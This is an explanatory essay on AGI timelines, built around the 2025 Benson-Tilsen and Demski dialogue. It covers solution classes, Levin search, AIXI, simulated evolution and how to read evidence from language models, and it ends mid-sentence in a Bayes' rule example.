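# How to measure partial progress toward AGI when the structure of the solution is unknown

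## The question, and the dispute that posed it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Serious estimates of when it will arrive range from the next couple of years to late in this century. Many researchers believe they know what broad kind of system an AGI will be, a very large neural network that a computer adjusts automatically until it performs well. They do not know what would have to happen inside the network to make it generally intelligent. Part of the disagreement about timing comes from the question of how much of the problem they have solved if they are right about the kind of system.

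The same problem arises outside computing. A chemist may be confident that some small molecule will cure a disease without knowing which one it is or whether the search will take two years or forty.

In a 2025 written exchange, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who have both done AI safety research, put the question clearly. Readers need a few technical terms to follow the exchange.

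### Basic terms

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. An input, such as a sentence or a picture, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer, until the last layer produces an output. Engineers start with random weights and improve them by gradient descent. They measure how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, calculate what small change to each weight would reduce the error, make all those changes at once, and repeat this many times. Deep learning means building many-layered networks in this way. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers, the examples and the measure of error, but the procedure finds the weights, so they can train a network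 successfully without being able to explain how it works.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. Companies have since added further stages of training, which Demski outlines in the dialogue. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, added training on human feedback. People judge the model's answers, a second network learns to imitate their judgements, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second network rates highly. Next-word training gives the model examples to copy, whereas training on human feedback is a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results. "Reasoning models", which arrived in September 2024, added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning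 before it answers, the program grades the answer, and training strengthens the ways of reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers count on some of the improvement carrying over to tasks that no program can grade.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A full one gives a probability distribution over years. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is a different test from the one at the start of this section. People call a timeline "short" when much of the probability falls within the next few years and "long" when it stretches over decades. Alexander's has features of both, with half the probability within eight years and a quarter after 2045.

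### The 2025 dialogue

Benson-Tilsen trained as a mathematician. In June 2017 he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. He gave up that work after seven years, having decided that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve the problem, the Genetic Literacy Project reports in *Singularity crisis ahead?*. He then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes the genetic engineering of human embryos, sperm and eggs in the hope that a later generation will contain many more people able to deal with AGI. The plan needs decades, so he has a practical reason to care how soon AGI will arrive. In his appeal for funds, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he lists AGI coming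 too soon for those children to help as the first way the project could fail.

Demski works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it takes for a system to reason and act on goals, and is best known for *Embedded Agency*, which he wrote with Scott Garrabrant. According to his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, he is a research scientist at AFFINE and studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

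Benson-Tilsen and Demski had talked about AGI timelines on and off, and then recorded a video conversation with a few other people attending. The recording is missing its beginning and its last third. Benson-Tilsen came away dissatisfied and still could not see how Demski and others had become confident that AGI was close. The two continued the conversation in writing on LessWrong, a discussion forum.

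Benson-Tilsen defended a fairly modest claim, that AGI is not extremely likely to come within ten years. He thought that people trying to reduce the risk of human extinction put too much of their effort into plans that help only if it does. Demski admitted that his own estimate depended on whom he had talked to last. He expected superintelligence in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen, and in single-digit years after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Lately he had leaned towards the shorter estimate. Benson-Tilsen told him to "argue or update", and Demski used the exchange to test whether his current view held up. He did not claim that anything he wrote ought to convince Benson-Tilsen. At the start, Demski gave near even odds of superintelligence by about 2030, and Benson-Tilsen gave a few per cent at most.

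Demski and Benson-Tilsen also disagreed about what to call the goal. Demski proposed using "AGI" for the fairly general systems that already existed and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a system that can do almost anything better than people can. He was contrasting existing systems with narrow AI, such as a chess engine or a program that looks for one kind of abnormality in X-rays, and he saw a very large gap in generality between LLMs and everything before them. Benson-Tilsen refused because half of their argument was about whether current systems were even remotely general, and he did not want to use a term that assumed an answer. He suggested "LP25" instead, for the learning programs of 2025. His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, defines AGI by how a system gets its effects. Humanity changes the world by working out how to work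 things out, then using what it learns to make powerful artefacts, and he defines AGI as an AI that has very large effects in the same way. A system could do many people's jobs without meeting that definition, so his forecast and Alexander's are about different events.

The dispute centred on the phrase "the right paradigm for AGI". Demski recalled that in 2016 he had privately given a 50% probability to deep learning being that paradigm, because he could not decide either way. Benson-Tilsen began his reply, "'Right paradigm?' Wrong question." He objected that the phrase is vague and invites bad inferences. Even if every component of the first AGI used deep learning, he wrote, a person could understand deep learning without knowing how to build an AGI, just as knowing that an AGI will be a computer program leaves almost everything about the program undecided.

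Demski replied later in the exchange by defining a paradigm as a collection of ways of thinking: concepts, terminology, styles of argument, standards of rigour and hands-on know-how. A paradigm is the right one for superintelligence if it is adequate to produce superintelligence given reasonable time, talent and other resources. He agreed that, on this definition, the bare idea of a computer program is not the right paradigm.

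The definition helps by separating two questions that the original phrase combined. The first is what an AGI will be made of, and the second is whether people who think and work as deep-learning researchers do would build one with reasonable resources. An AGI could consist entirely of deep networks and still depend on ideas that the field lacks and would not reach by its usual methods. Even if the paradigm is adequate, the definition gives no timeline until someone specifies how much time counts as reasonable, because a paradigm that needs five years and one that needs fifty could both pass as "right". Demski noted that one could write specific amounts of resources into the definition.

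### Three things "progress" can mean

When Demski said he doubted that AI still needed big, once-a-century insights to make progress, Benson-Tilsen replied, "There's progress, and then on the other hand there's progress." He thought scores on standard tests could keep rising without being much of a guide to how close AGI was. "Progress" has at least three meanings here, and much of the argument about timelines depends on switching between them.

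Progress toward AGI can mean better performance, when systems do more tasks than before or do the same tasks more reliably. It can also mean that people have more of the ideas they need to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen's essay gives examples of ideas large enough to count, which include gradient descent, probability distributions, universal computation and search. Or it can mean that less work remains before a system is finished, measured in years, money or researchers' labour. Forecasters want to know how much work remains, but most of what anyone can observe directly is performance.

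A bridge shows how much these can differ. Halfway through construction, the builders have put up half the steel and spent half the money, but the bridge's performance is still zero because it carries no traffic. When the engineers finished the drawings, they had all the ideas they needed, with nearly all the labour still to come. If the town meanwhile puts a bigger ferry on the river, more cars cross each day than before, but the bridge is no closer to opening.

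The town knows what "half the steel" means because its drawings show how much the whole bridge needs. AI researchers have no such drawings for AGI. If they already have four important ideas, those might be four out of five or four out of fifty, and researchers can't tell which from the list. Benson-Tilsen says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires, only an impression that the field is not there yet. In his closing remarks in the dialogue, he granted that a bridge is far more likely when people are trying to build one. But to predict that they will finish within a few years, he argued, one has to know something about what a first bridge takes and how much of that is still unresolved.

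The remaining work can also shrink without any new ideas. Demski pointed to research on cognitive architectures, designs for a whole mind assembled from interacting parts, where several generations of graduate students might take thirty years to turn a professor's overall vision into working software. If AI systems cut the programming to a few weeks, researchers could try out every untested proposal of this kind. Nobody would understand intelligence any better when the tools arrived, but the wait for AGI might already be much shorter, and someone counting only missing ideas would overlook that change.

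Demski and Benson-Tilsen hardly differed about performance itself. Both accepted that the models of 2025 did a great variety of tasks well, did badly on tasks unlike those in their training, and needed far more data than a person does to learn the same thing. They disagreed about how much one can infer from this performance about the ideas researchers already have, and so about the work that remains. By the end, Demski had lowered his probability, and Benson-Tilsen said he still had not heard the reasons he was asking for.

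By late 2026, a year of fast improvement on most of the tests that researchers set for AI systems had not settled the dispute. Rob Wiblin (2026), a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reviewed the evidence of acceleration that July and found it less decisive than it first appears. He counts the gap between tidy tasks and messy real-world ones among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), whose writer had seen several new models beat his expectations, uses a separate label for easily checked software tasks that call for no new ideas.

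## The class of a solution and its internal structure

Benson-Tilsen's objection to the phrase "right paradigm" rests on the difference between knowing what sort of thing a solution is and knowing how it works. A solution class is a broad set of designs that contains a working one, or that people believe contains one. "Computer programs" is a solution class for AGI, and "networks trained by gradient descent" is a narrower one. The internal structure of a solution is the set of further choices that make a particular design in the class work. For an ordinary program, these are the instructions and their order. For a trained network, they include the arrangement of the layers, the training examples, the measure of error and the final weights.

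A class can contain a working design that nobody can find. The reachable designs in a class are those that a given search or training procedure would find with the available computing power, data and time. They depend on the procedure as well as the class. For example, a combination lock with six dials has a million settings, and only one opens it. A thief who tries one setting a second may need about eleven and a half days. If the lock is worn and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit, the thief needs at most sixty tries.

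Demski defines the right paradigm as one that can succeed with reasonable time, talent and resources, so the definition concerns designs that people can reach. The claim "AGI will be a computer program" specifies only the class to which the solution belongs.

### Turing computation

In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that, given suitable instructions, can do any calculation that any other machine of its kind can do. Someone new to this idea, called universal computation, learns a lot from hearing that AGI will be a computer program, because it means that AGI needs no special material and that an ordinary computer could run it in principle, if the computer were large and fast enough.

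Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls the statement important and counts it as progress for anyone who did not already understand computation. But he compares discovering the class to drawing a cordon closer to the mouth of a cave. The people outside feel that they have the question surrounded, and they have made some progress, but nobody has gone in, and they have not learned how deep the cave is or how its passages branch. Benson-Tilsen warns that the comparison only sort of applies. One weakness is that a cordon never helps anyone explore a cave, whereas some solution classes come with a method for searching them.

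The physicist David Deutsch had made a similar distinction in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon* (abridged in Oxford Martin School, 2012). Deutsch argues from physics that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as one likes. Brains are physical objects, so some program can do what brains do, and AGI must be possible. The argument does not identify the program. In Deutsch's judgement, after six decades of research, nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

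The claim that AGI is possible is much the stronger of the two, because it needs only the premise that computers can simulate the physics of the brain. The claim that there has been no progress depends on Deutsch's own view that an AGI must create new explanations by conjecture and criticism, as Karl Popper thought scientists do. Deutsch adds in the full essay, quoted in ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that programmers cannot reach AGI by improving programs at tasks they already perform, "no matter by how much". In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he expects AI to arrive instead in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. Someone who accepts Deutsch's view of AGI need not count anything that language models have done since 2012 as progress, which makes the claim of no progress hard to refute. It also leaves forecasters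 with nothing to observe before the jump.

Deutsch was nevertheless willing to believe that very little was missing. He reasoned that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the information for producing it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A single idea might therefore be enough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". A reader in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet* pointed out a gap in this reasoning. If intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the fourth accounts for the whole difference between the species. But the fourth would be useless by itself, and a programmer who starts with none has to find all four. The proof that AGI is possible is consistent with either one missing idea or several.

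Another reader in the same discussion suggested that a program could generate explanations at random and check them against the data, which would be inefficient but would work. The reply was that testing every possible program is not a workable approach, even if it seems to describe the class that contains workable approaches. Computer scientists have worked out how much computation such a search would take.

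### Levin search and AIXI

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method for solving problems whose answers are easy to check. One such problem is finding two numbers whose product is a given large number, because you can check a candidate answer with one multiplication.

The idea is easiest to see with two programs. Suppose that A and B might both solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, suggests running both at half speed and stopping when the first one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the faster program would have taken alone. Levin search does the same with all possible programs. There are infinitely many of them, so they cannot have equal shares of the computer's time, and longer programs get smaller shares. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) sets the procedure out in numbered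 phases:

1. In phase *i*, take every program that is at most *i* bits long. A bit is a single yes-or-no choice.
2. Run each program of length *L* for at most 2^(*i*−*L*) steps, including the steps needed to check its output.
3. If an output passes the check, stop. Otherwise begin phase *i* + 1.

In phase 10, a program of 3 bits gets 128 steps and a program of 10 bits gets one. In phase 11 these allowances double, and programs of 11 bits get their first step. No complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total for phase *i* to at most 2^*i* steps.

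If any program solves the problem, the search will eventually find a solution. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the search time when all the programs run in parallel. If a program that solves the problem is *l* bits long, the search takes at most 2^*l* times as long as running that program and checking its answer. Running the programs in phases takes a few times longer. The factor 2^*l* doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so theorists who ignore constant factors call the method optimal. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, an article based on a 2021 talk, Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov was unimpressed by this kind of optimality and thought it too abstract.

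For a solving program of 100 bits, about the storage a computer uses for a twelve-letter word, the factor is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If the program needs one second to run and have its answer checked, the search could take 1.3 × 10^30 seconds, or 4 × 10^22 years, which is about three trillion times the age of the universe. Each further bit doubles the time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) attributes the method's limited use in practice to the size of this factor.

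The factor comes from not knowing the program's internal structure. If researchers could work out 60 of the 100 bits in advance, the factor would fall to 2^40, about 1.1 trillion, and a million computers sharing the work could finish in under two weeks. With no bits known, the same computers would need 4 × 10^16 years.

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a more general version, in which each program's share of the time depends on how likely the searcher thinks it is to work. If the searcher gives the right program a probability of one in a thousand, the search takes about a thousand times as long as running that program alone. Someone who has narrowed the choice to two techniques and gives each half the time takes at most twice as long as with the better one alone, even if the other would have taken 10,000 times as long. Practical methods inspired by Levin search therefore start from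 a restricted set of programs, so someone has to know how to restrict it.

Hutter's algorithm replaces the enormous factor with a factor of five. It looks for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and spends most of its time on the program with the best proven time so far. But finding a proof adds time that doubles with every bit of the proof's length, and Hutter calls the resulting bounds "tremendous". The method also requires an exact specification of the problem, and Hutter writes that the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

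Hutter's AIXI specifies an ideal intelligent agent. The agent acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. Before each action, it considers every program that could have produced its observations, giving shorter programs more weight, and then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because that would require working out the results of infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. Hutter also designed a limited version that outperforms any other agent limited to time *t* and length *l*. It needs computing time of order *t* × 2^*l*, so at 100 bits the factor is again about 10^30. Researchers can therefore define a very capable agent exactly, and have a procedure for approximating it, without knowing how to build one that is practical to run.

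Levin doubts that the constant factors have to be enormous. He argues that because human brains evolved for jumping about in trees and yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. The constant factor depends partly on the language used for the programs being searched, and in a language that wastes no bits, the solving program might be short. He leaves open whether any algorithm for such problems comes within a factor of ten of the best possible. In a 2010 report listed in ECCC's online archive under *Reports tagged with Universal Search*, Luca Trevisan studied the related question of whether the factor could grow as a fixed power of the program's length instead of exponentially. If the power were three, the factor for a 100-bit program would be a million. Levin's doubt is a reason not to assume that a factor of 2^100 is unavoidable,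 but if brains contain such a language, it came from evolution, and researchers would still have to discover it before they could use it.

### What a network can express and what it can learn

A neural network computes a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In the late 1980s, mathematicians proved the universal approximation theorems. These show that a network with a single layer between its input and output can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, as closely as one likes, if the layer has enough units, the points where the network adds up weighted numbers. The theorems suggest an easy argument about AGI. If a person's thinking amounts to some function from what they have seen and heard to what they do next, then a large enough network with the right weights could approximate it.

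The theorems do not promise that the network will be of a practical size. One crude construction is a look-up table with a unit for every possible input, which takes 2^100 units for 100 yes-or-no inputs. Many functions need far fewer, but even then gradient descent may fail to find the weights. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of 50 particular switches are on. A small network can express this rule exactly. But on random settings of the switches, a network that tracks 49 of the right ones and ignores the fiftieth predicts the lamp correctly only half the time, no better than guessing. The error does not fall as the network gets closer to the rule, so gradient descent gets almost no information about how to adjust the weights.

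An ability is expressible if some setting of the weights produces it, and learnable if training would arrive at such a setting. Benson-Tilsen and Demski argued over this difference. Benson-Tilsen had written that "the important stuff" was missing from researchers' hypothesis space, the set of possible solutions their methods consider. He expected the reply that a really big network must contain the right kind of circuit at some setting of its weights. He thought this reply silly, because nobody can pick the best of all circuits of a given size. Companies run particular training procedures on particular data, so he proposed the term "accessible hypothesis space", which is close to what this report calls "reachable designs".

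Demski accepted the correction. He wrote that to defend his forecast, he had to argue that the important patterns were available for training to select and that the data represented them well enough for this to happen. One could partly make up for the other, since a pattern that the network represents easily needs less support from the data. He thought this was probably the crux of the disagreement.

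Benson-Tilsen doubted that the data contained enough of the thinking behind published work. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out nearly all the false starts and discarded combinations of ideas that led to them. He regards those who have written about how they think, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, as rare exceptions, and even long introspection would miss most of the process. Demski agreed that a scaled-up language model would not learn to predict authors by simulating their brains, but he still expected "more of the same" to capture the habits of thought that matter.

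Part of Demski's evidence was the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language that a person learns from. Entrants matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by adjusting the design and training on the same text more times. This counted against Demski's earlier belief that transformers, the type of network behind current LLMs, could not represent human concepts properly and had to memorise many separate cases instead, which should have required more data. Benson-Tilsen answered that the resulting models were much worse than current ones, and asked what the point was. The result does show that a change of procedure can bring designs within reach while the class stays the same. Demski extrapolated from it, suggesting that a larger effort might match GPT-4 with the same amount of data. He also wrote that a transformer, however large it is and however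 much it is trained, cannot match nested brackets beyond some depth, whereas a person who makes the effort can keep going.

### Simulated evolution

Natural selection has produced general intelligence once. To imitate it, a programmer would create a varied population of simple artificial creatures, let them compete in a simulated world, copy the more successful ones with random changes, and repeat the process for very many generations. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that, with enough compute, people will eventually be able to find an AGI this way if they have not already built one by other means.

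Ajeya Cotra quantified the idea in a 2020 report on the compute needed for transformative AI. She estimated that animals' nervous systems performed about 10^41 arithmetic operations from the first neurons to modern humans. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three million billion years to do that many. This was the most demanding biological comparison in her forecast, and she meant it as a generous allowance for a search that starts with almost no insight.

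10^41 is small compared with the computation a blind search would need. It is about 2^136, so Levin search could use all of it looking for a 136-bit program. The human genome holds about six billion bits, and even if only a tiny part of them matters for intelligence, natural selection determined far more than 136. This was possible because selection could act on small improvements long before humans existed. An animal that learned slightly better than its neighbours could leave more offspring.

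In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that a big enough simulated evolution would work eventually. He argues that this does not make AGI likely very soon, partly because the simulation would be hard to set up. He expects most attempts to produce creatures that never get far beyond the abilities the programmers gave them. The programmers could simulate physics in more detail, or try many different worlds until one led somewhere interesting, but both would need more compute. Shortcuts meant to make artificial evolution use less compute than natural evolution might also cut off directions that the search needed.

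His other reason is that evolution takes a lot of serial time, because each generation has to live before selection can act on it, and extra computers do not remove the wait. He thinks there are probably many clever ways to shorten it, but finding them would take significant new ideas. Neither objection includes an estimate of the delay, but they do show that Cotra's count of operations leaves out the work of designing a world in which those operations would lead to intelligence.

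Daniel Kokotajlo offered animal breeding as a counterexample, since breeders have changed animals a great deal while understanding almost nothing of their biology. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders choose among genomes that evolution has already refined, so nearly any healthy offspring gives them something useful to select from. AI researchers have nothing comparable to start from. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if they could mix and mutate software copies of whole human brains.

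Deutsch had a different objection to artificial evolution, which readers quoted in *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet*. Evolving a program that can converse like a person requires something to judge the candidates, and a judge that could recognise success would already need that ability. A reader answered that the judge only has to provide some information about which candidates are better, and that complex games such as Go and poker, or simulated hunting, might be enough to start with. Deutsch's objection holds against a search that needs a final verdict on each candidate, which natural selection never had.

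### An example with 1,000 choices

A hypothetical example shows how much the quality of such information matters. Suppose a design requires 1,000 yes-or-no choices, each with one correct answer, and researchers discover a solution class that settles 100 of them.

If a test shows only whether a complete design works, the researchers have to search blindly. The discovery cut the number of possible designs from 2^1000 (about 10^301) to 2^900 (about 8 × 10^270), leaving one in every 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tested a billion billion designs a second would still need more than 10^245 years to try all the remaining designs.

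Now suppose the researchers can test each choice separately, as the thief can with the clicking lock. They need at most 900 more tests, which would take up to about two and a half years at one test a day. Knowing the class has saved them 100 days.

Most real problems fall between these extremes, because some choices can be evaluated only in combination. The table gives the largest number of tests needed when the choices come in blocks and each test shows whether a whole block is right.

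| Choices in each block | Tests without the class | Tests with the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 92,160 |
| 50 | 2.3 × 10^16 | 2.0 × 10^16 |
| All of them | 1.1 × 10^301 | 8.5 × 10^270 |

In the first three rows, knowing the class saves a tenth of the work, but the size of the blocks matters far more. A class that settled none of the choices but let researchers test each one separately would leave 1,000 tests, while a class that settled 100 choices and gave no other help would leave 2^900. The number of designs a class excludes is therefore a poor measure of progress. It matters more whether the class comes with tests that show which incomplete or faulty designs are closer to working.

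The example assumes that only one design works. If a great many designs work, even a blind search may find one quickly. Nobody knows what fraction of possible AGI designs would work.

Deep learning does much better on this measure than the class "computer programs". Gradient descent improves billions of weights together, so engineers don't have to test them one by one. Researchers also get quick feedback on their own decisions. Demski thinks AI capabilities are relatively easy to advance because people can try things and see whether they work.

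The feedback covers only what the training and the experiments measure. Benson-Tilsen contrasts it with natural selection, which acts on whole lives. Evolution can favour a small genetic change that makes a mind more successful after twenty years of growth, whether the change affects half-second thoughts or five-year projects. AI training mostly rewards short tasks with clear results, and researchers choose their methods mainly based on small training runs because large ones are expensive. Benson-Tilsen expects this quicker feedback to help people reach AGI about a million times faster than evolution did. He also expects it to produce lopsided systems along the way, strong in abilities that can be tested quickly and weak in those that take years to prove useful. Demski agreed with him that the systems would be lopsided in this way.

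## The argument that finding the class shows little

Benson-Tilsen thinks that many people who expect AGI soon have found a solution class and mistaken it for most of the solution. In the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen set out his own view as a numbered argument and asked Demski which step he rejected. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, meaning general insights into how to build a learning or thinking system.
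2. Computer hardware does not contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel is not by default a bridge. Before looking at the evidence, one should therefore expect AGI to be a rather long way off.
3. There is no strong body of evidence that researchers have all or most of the ideas.
4. Forecasters should therefore treat themselves as largely uninformed, with some lean towards earlier dates.
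5. An uninformed forecast spreads its probability over many years, so it is a long timeline.

### The premises and Demski's replies

**Several ideas.** Benson-Tilsen's main reason for the first premise is that complicated things that work are rare. A vat of amino acids does not come to life just because it is big. He also thinks the ideas are hard to find. Based on the history of ideas, he expects most people to have none in a lifetime, a lucky person to have one, and a great genius to have several. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* he also claims, "though not super strongly", that some of the ideas are still missing, but this is not part of the premise.

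Some people reject the premise because of the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly beaten programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a task. Some conclude that computing power is all that matters. Benson-Tilsen answers that somebody still has to discover the general methods. Deep learning and large-scale search, the usual examples of the lesson, are themselves algorithmic ideas.

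Demski accepted that AGI needs several ideas but expected them to be easier to find. In his experience, a programmer can combine a few improvements to make a typical algorithm ten or a hundred times faster. He imagined that a rocket engineer might improve an engine several times in a career without being a genius. He also thought that the choice of technique had mattered less in AI than how well people carried it out. These examples show that improvements can be easy to find once something already works, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI has reached that stage. Demski acknowledged the difficulty, remarking that whether past AI progress is a fair guide to the rest seemed to be the same question as the whole debate.

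**Steel and bridges.** Demski agreed that silicon does not come with the ideas built in, but said that bridges become much more likely once people are trying to build them. He denied that the point about silicon implied anything about how far off AGI is, and asked whether the same argument would show that bridges are always a long way off. A reader replied that bridges were a long way off at most times when there were none. Demski answered that simple bridges are useful and easy to make, so they were never far off once there were people.

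The disagreement was about what a forecaster should take as known before looking at the evidence. If all you know is that steel doesn't assemble itself, you won't expect cities or computers either. Demski argued that you then have to adjust for the entire modern world, including the many people in the computing industry, and not only for facts that are obviously about AGI. Benson-Tilsen explained that he had always had a human builder in mind, who still has to understand loads to make a bridge from a heap of beams.

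Demski then offered two analogies. In his own, an architect throws so much steel into a river that the heap rises above the water and people can drive across, with no guarantee of safety. In the one he attributed to Benson-Tilsen, the builders lack even an intuitive grasp of gravity. Benson-Tilsen said the second was closer to his guess, and added that the heap would collapse under the first truck. A forecaster can't tell from the analogies alone which one fits AI, so the argument depends on evidence about which ideas researchers already have.

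Demski replied to the third premise by saying, "I can talk to my computer like I would a human." Benson-Tilsen said that this was true in some respects but false in other, important ones. He wanted to have seen a proof of concept for AGI's core elements before forecasting AGI within a few years, and he thought Demski wavered over whether the systems of 2025 were one. Demski had wondered whether they would both count conversation as strong evidence if it were not for Benson-Tilsen's "missing update" argument, discussed below.

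**From ignorance to a long timeline.** Demski gave extra probability to AGI arriving before 2030, because spending on computing power cannot keep growing so fast after that, but he did not answer the last two steps separately. The argument also has a gap, because someone who knows nothing about how many ideas are missing has to allow that the number might be one or none. In the discussion below the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen gives AGI a chance of about 1% or less by the end of 2030. To get from ignorance to a figure that low, one must also believe that important ideas are missing and that people find such ideas slowly.

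### "No blockers remain"

Benson-Tilsen's essay rejects three common arguments that recent progress means AGI is near. One is that researchers have removed an obstacle that held back earlier systems, so AGI could now come at any time.

An engineer with a complete aircraft design that needs only a lighter engine can reasonably expect to fly soon after someone builds that engine. But *Views on when AGI comes* points out that people who say AGI needs only one more part usually don't claim to have a design, and think they can do without one. Benson-Tilsen answers that bridges don't hold weight merely because nothing is stopping them.

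He grants that in some settings things work unless there is a visible problem. A designer who has made many similar gadgets can assume that the next one will work too, unless the plan calls for some impossible metal. Like the animal breeders in Kokotajlo's example, the designer draws on solutions that already work, whereas AI researchers have none for AGI.

Another version of the argument is that so many people are competing to build AGI that one of them will succeed unless something blocks them all. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is roughly true, but calls it an accounting mistake when people use it to show that the field already understands enough. They are counting ideas that somebody will have later as a reason why no more ideas are needed now. Researchers may well find the missing ideas, but we cannot infer how many are missing from the number of people looking.

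### "We just need X"

A second way of reasoning is to name the last part missing for AGI. The essay lists memory, continual learning, self-play and AI systems that do AI research among the usual candidates.

In self-play, a system learns by playing against itself. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became extremely strong at chess and Go this way. It never ran out of practice games, and its opponent improved as fast as it did. People reason that current methods can learn anything with enough data, that self-play supplies endless data, and that AGI must therefore be close.

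Benson-Tilsen replies that AlphaZero is one example of self-play, and not a very rich one. A program playing a copy of itself at a board game has little of the structure found in children's play or in competition between evolving animals. People imagine what self-play could do in its most powerful form, but the form they have is one that works for some games. He likens the mistake to the politician's syllogism: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this.

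In the readers' discussion of the dialogue, one reader argued that the lack of continual learning and long-term memory explains nearly everything LLMs do badly. The weights of an ordinary LLM stop changing when training ends. After that it can use the text in front of it, but it does not learn from experience as an employee does over months in a job. In one public experiment, Anthropic's model Claude got stuck going in circles in the video game *Pokémon*, which the reader put down to its forgetting what it had tried. The reader thought the same weakness would prevent a model from reaching a big insight, because people build big insights from small ones and a model keeps losing the small ones.

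Demski was not convinced, because more training during use looked to him much like giving the model more data, which had helped only modestly. He thought the real need was to learn more from fewer examples. Benson-Tilsen objected to the form of the argument. He agreed that brains learn continually and that this is part of why they work. But neurons can also carry out any computation a Turing machine can, and nobody would conclude that any program able to do the same must be as clever as a brain. He saw no better reason to conclude this about any program that learns continually.

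Another reader objected that the case for continual learning was at least an argument, even if Benson-Tilsen thought it a bad one. That seems fair, because the first reader had proposed a cause for particular failures, and developers can test it by giving a model lasting memory and checking whether the failures stop. Benson-Tilsen showed that the argument was incomplete, but its conclusion could still be true.

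Mateusz Bagiński, who had attended the recorded conversation, generalized the objection. Whenever Benson-Tilsen named something LLMs could not do, Demski could suggest a plausible fix. Bagiński thought Demski should infer from this pattern that there would be further shortcomings nobody had named yet. Demski answered that AI developers can fail as often as they like and try again, and that they don't have to fix every shortcoming themselves. They only need to fix enough for AI systems to speed up AI research, and those systems can then help with the rest.

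Bagiński replied that unlimited tries make eventual success likely, whereas Demski had given a 60% probability by 2030. Bagiński also suspected that many of the failures share a deeper cause, which would remain if developers fixed the failures one at a time. Demski thought developers might discover that cause by fixing individual failures.

### Fluent language and understanding

The third inference goes from what a system says to what it understands. Benson-Tilsen's example is category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. If a person explains it well, a listener can safely assume that the person would recognise the same structure in an unfamiliar setting, and could change a definition and have some sense of which facts still held. The assumption is safe because people rarely learn to say such things without coming to understand them.

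According to *Views on when AGI comes*, this does not carry over to LLMs. Their developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by examples, but many of the best signs of understanding take a long time to appear, are hard to score and leave few examples behind. Benson-Tilsen thinks that image generators are about as impressive as LLMs, but that they impress people less because computers were already known for producing intricate images, while only humans had produced intricate text.

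Demski had noticed something similar. He could discuss category theory with an LLM at length and find no mistakes, but when he asked it to apply the same knowledge in a slightly new way, it made elementary errors. He had not tried this with the newer reasoning models, however, and he suspected that the errors had a cause other than a lack of understanding. Training pushes a model to answer the question and discourages admissions of ignorance, so it may argue for a bad proof even when it can recognize a valid one. If he is right, poor answers as well as fluent ones can mislead us about how much a model understands.

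### The missing update

When an AI system does something impressive, people usually conclude that the system is more intelligent than they had thought. Benson-Tilsen agrees that they should, but argues that they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. He calls this second conclusion the missing update because people tend to leave it out.

Chess is an older case. Many people once took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. Then programs that could do nothing else beat the best human players by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

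A made-up example shows how much the second conclusion can matter. Suppose that before LLMs existed, you gave a new system a 5% chance of having general intelligence. You thought that a system with it would be 90% likely to converse fluently, and a system without it only 1% likely. Then the system converses fluently. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has general intelligence is now

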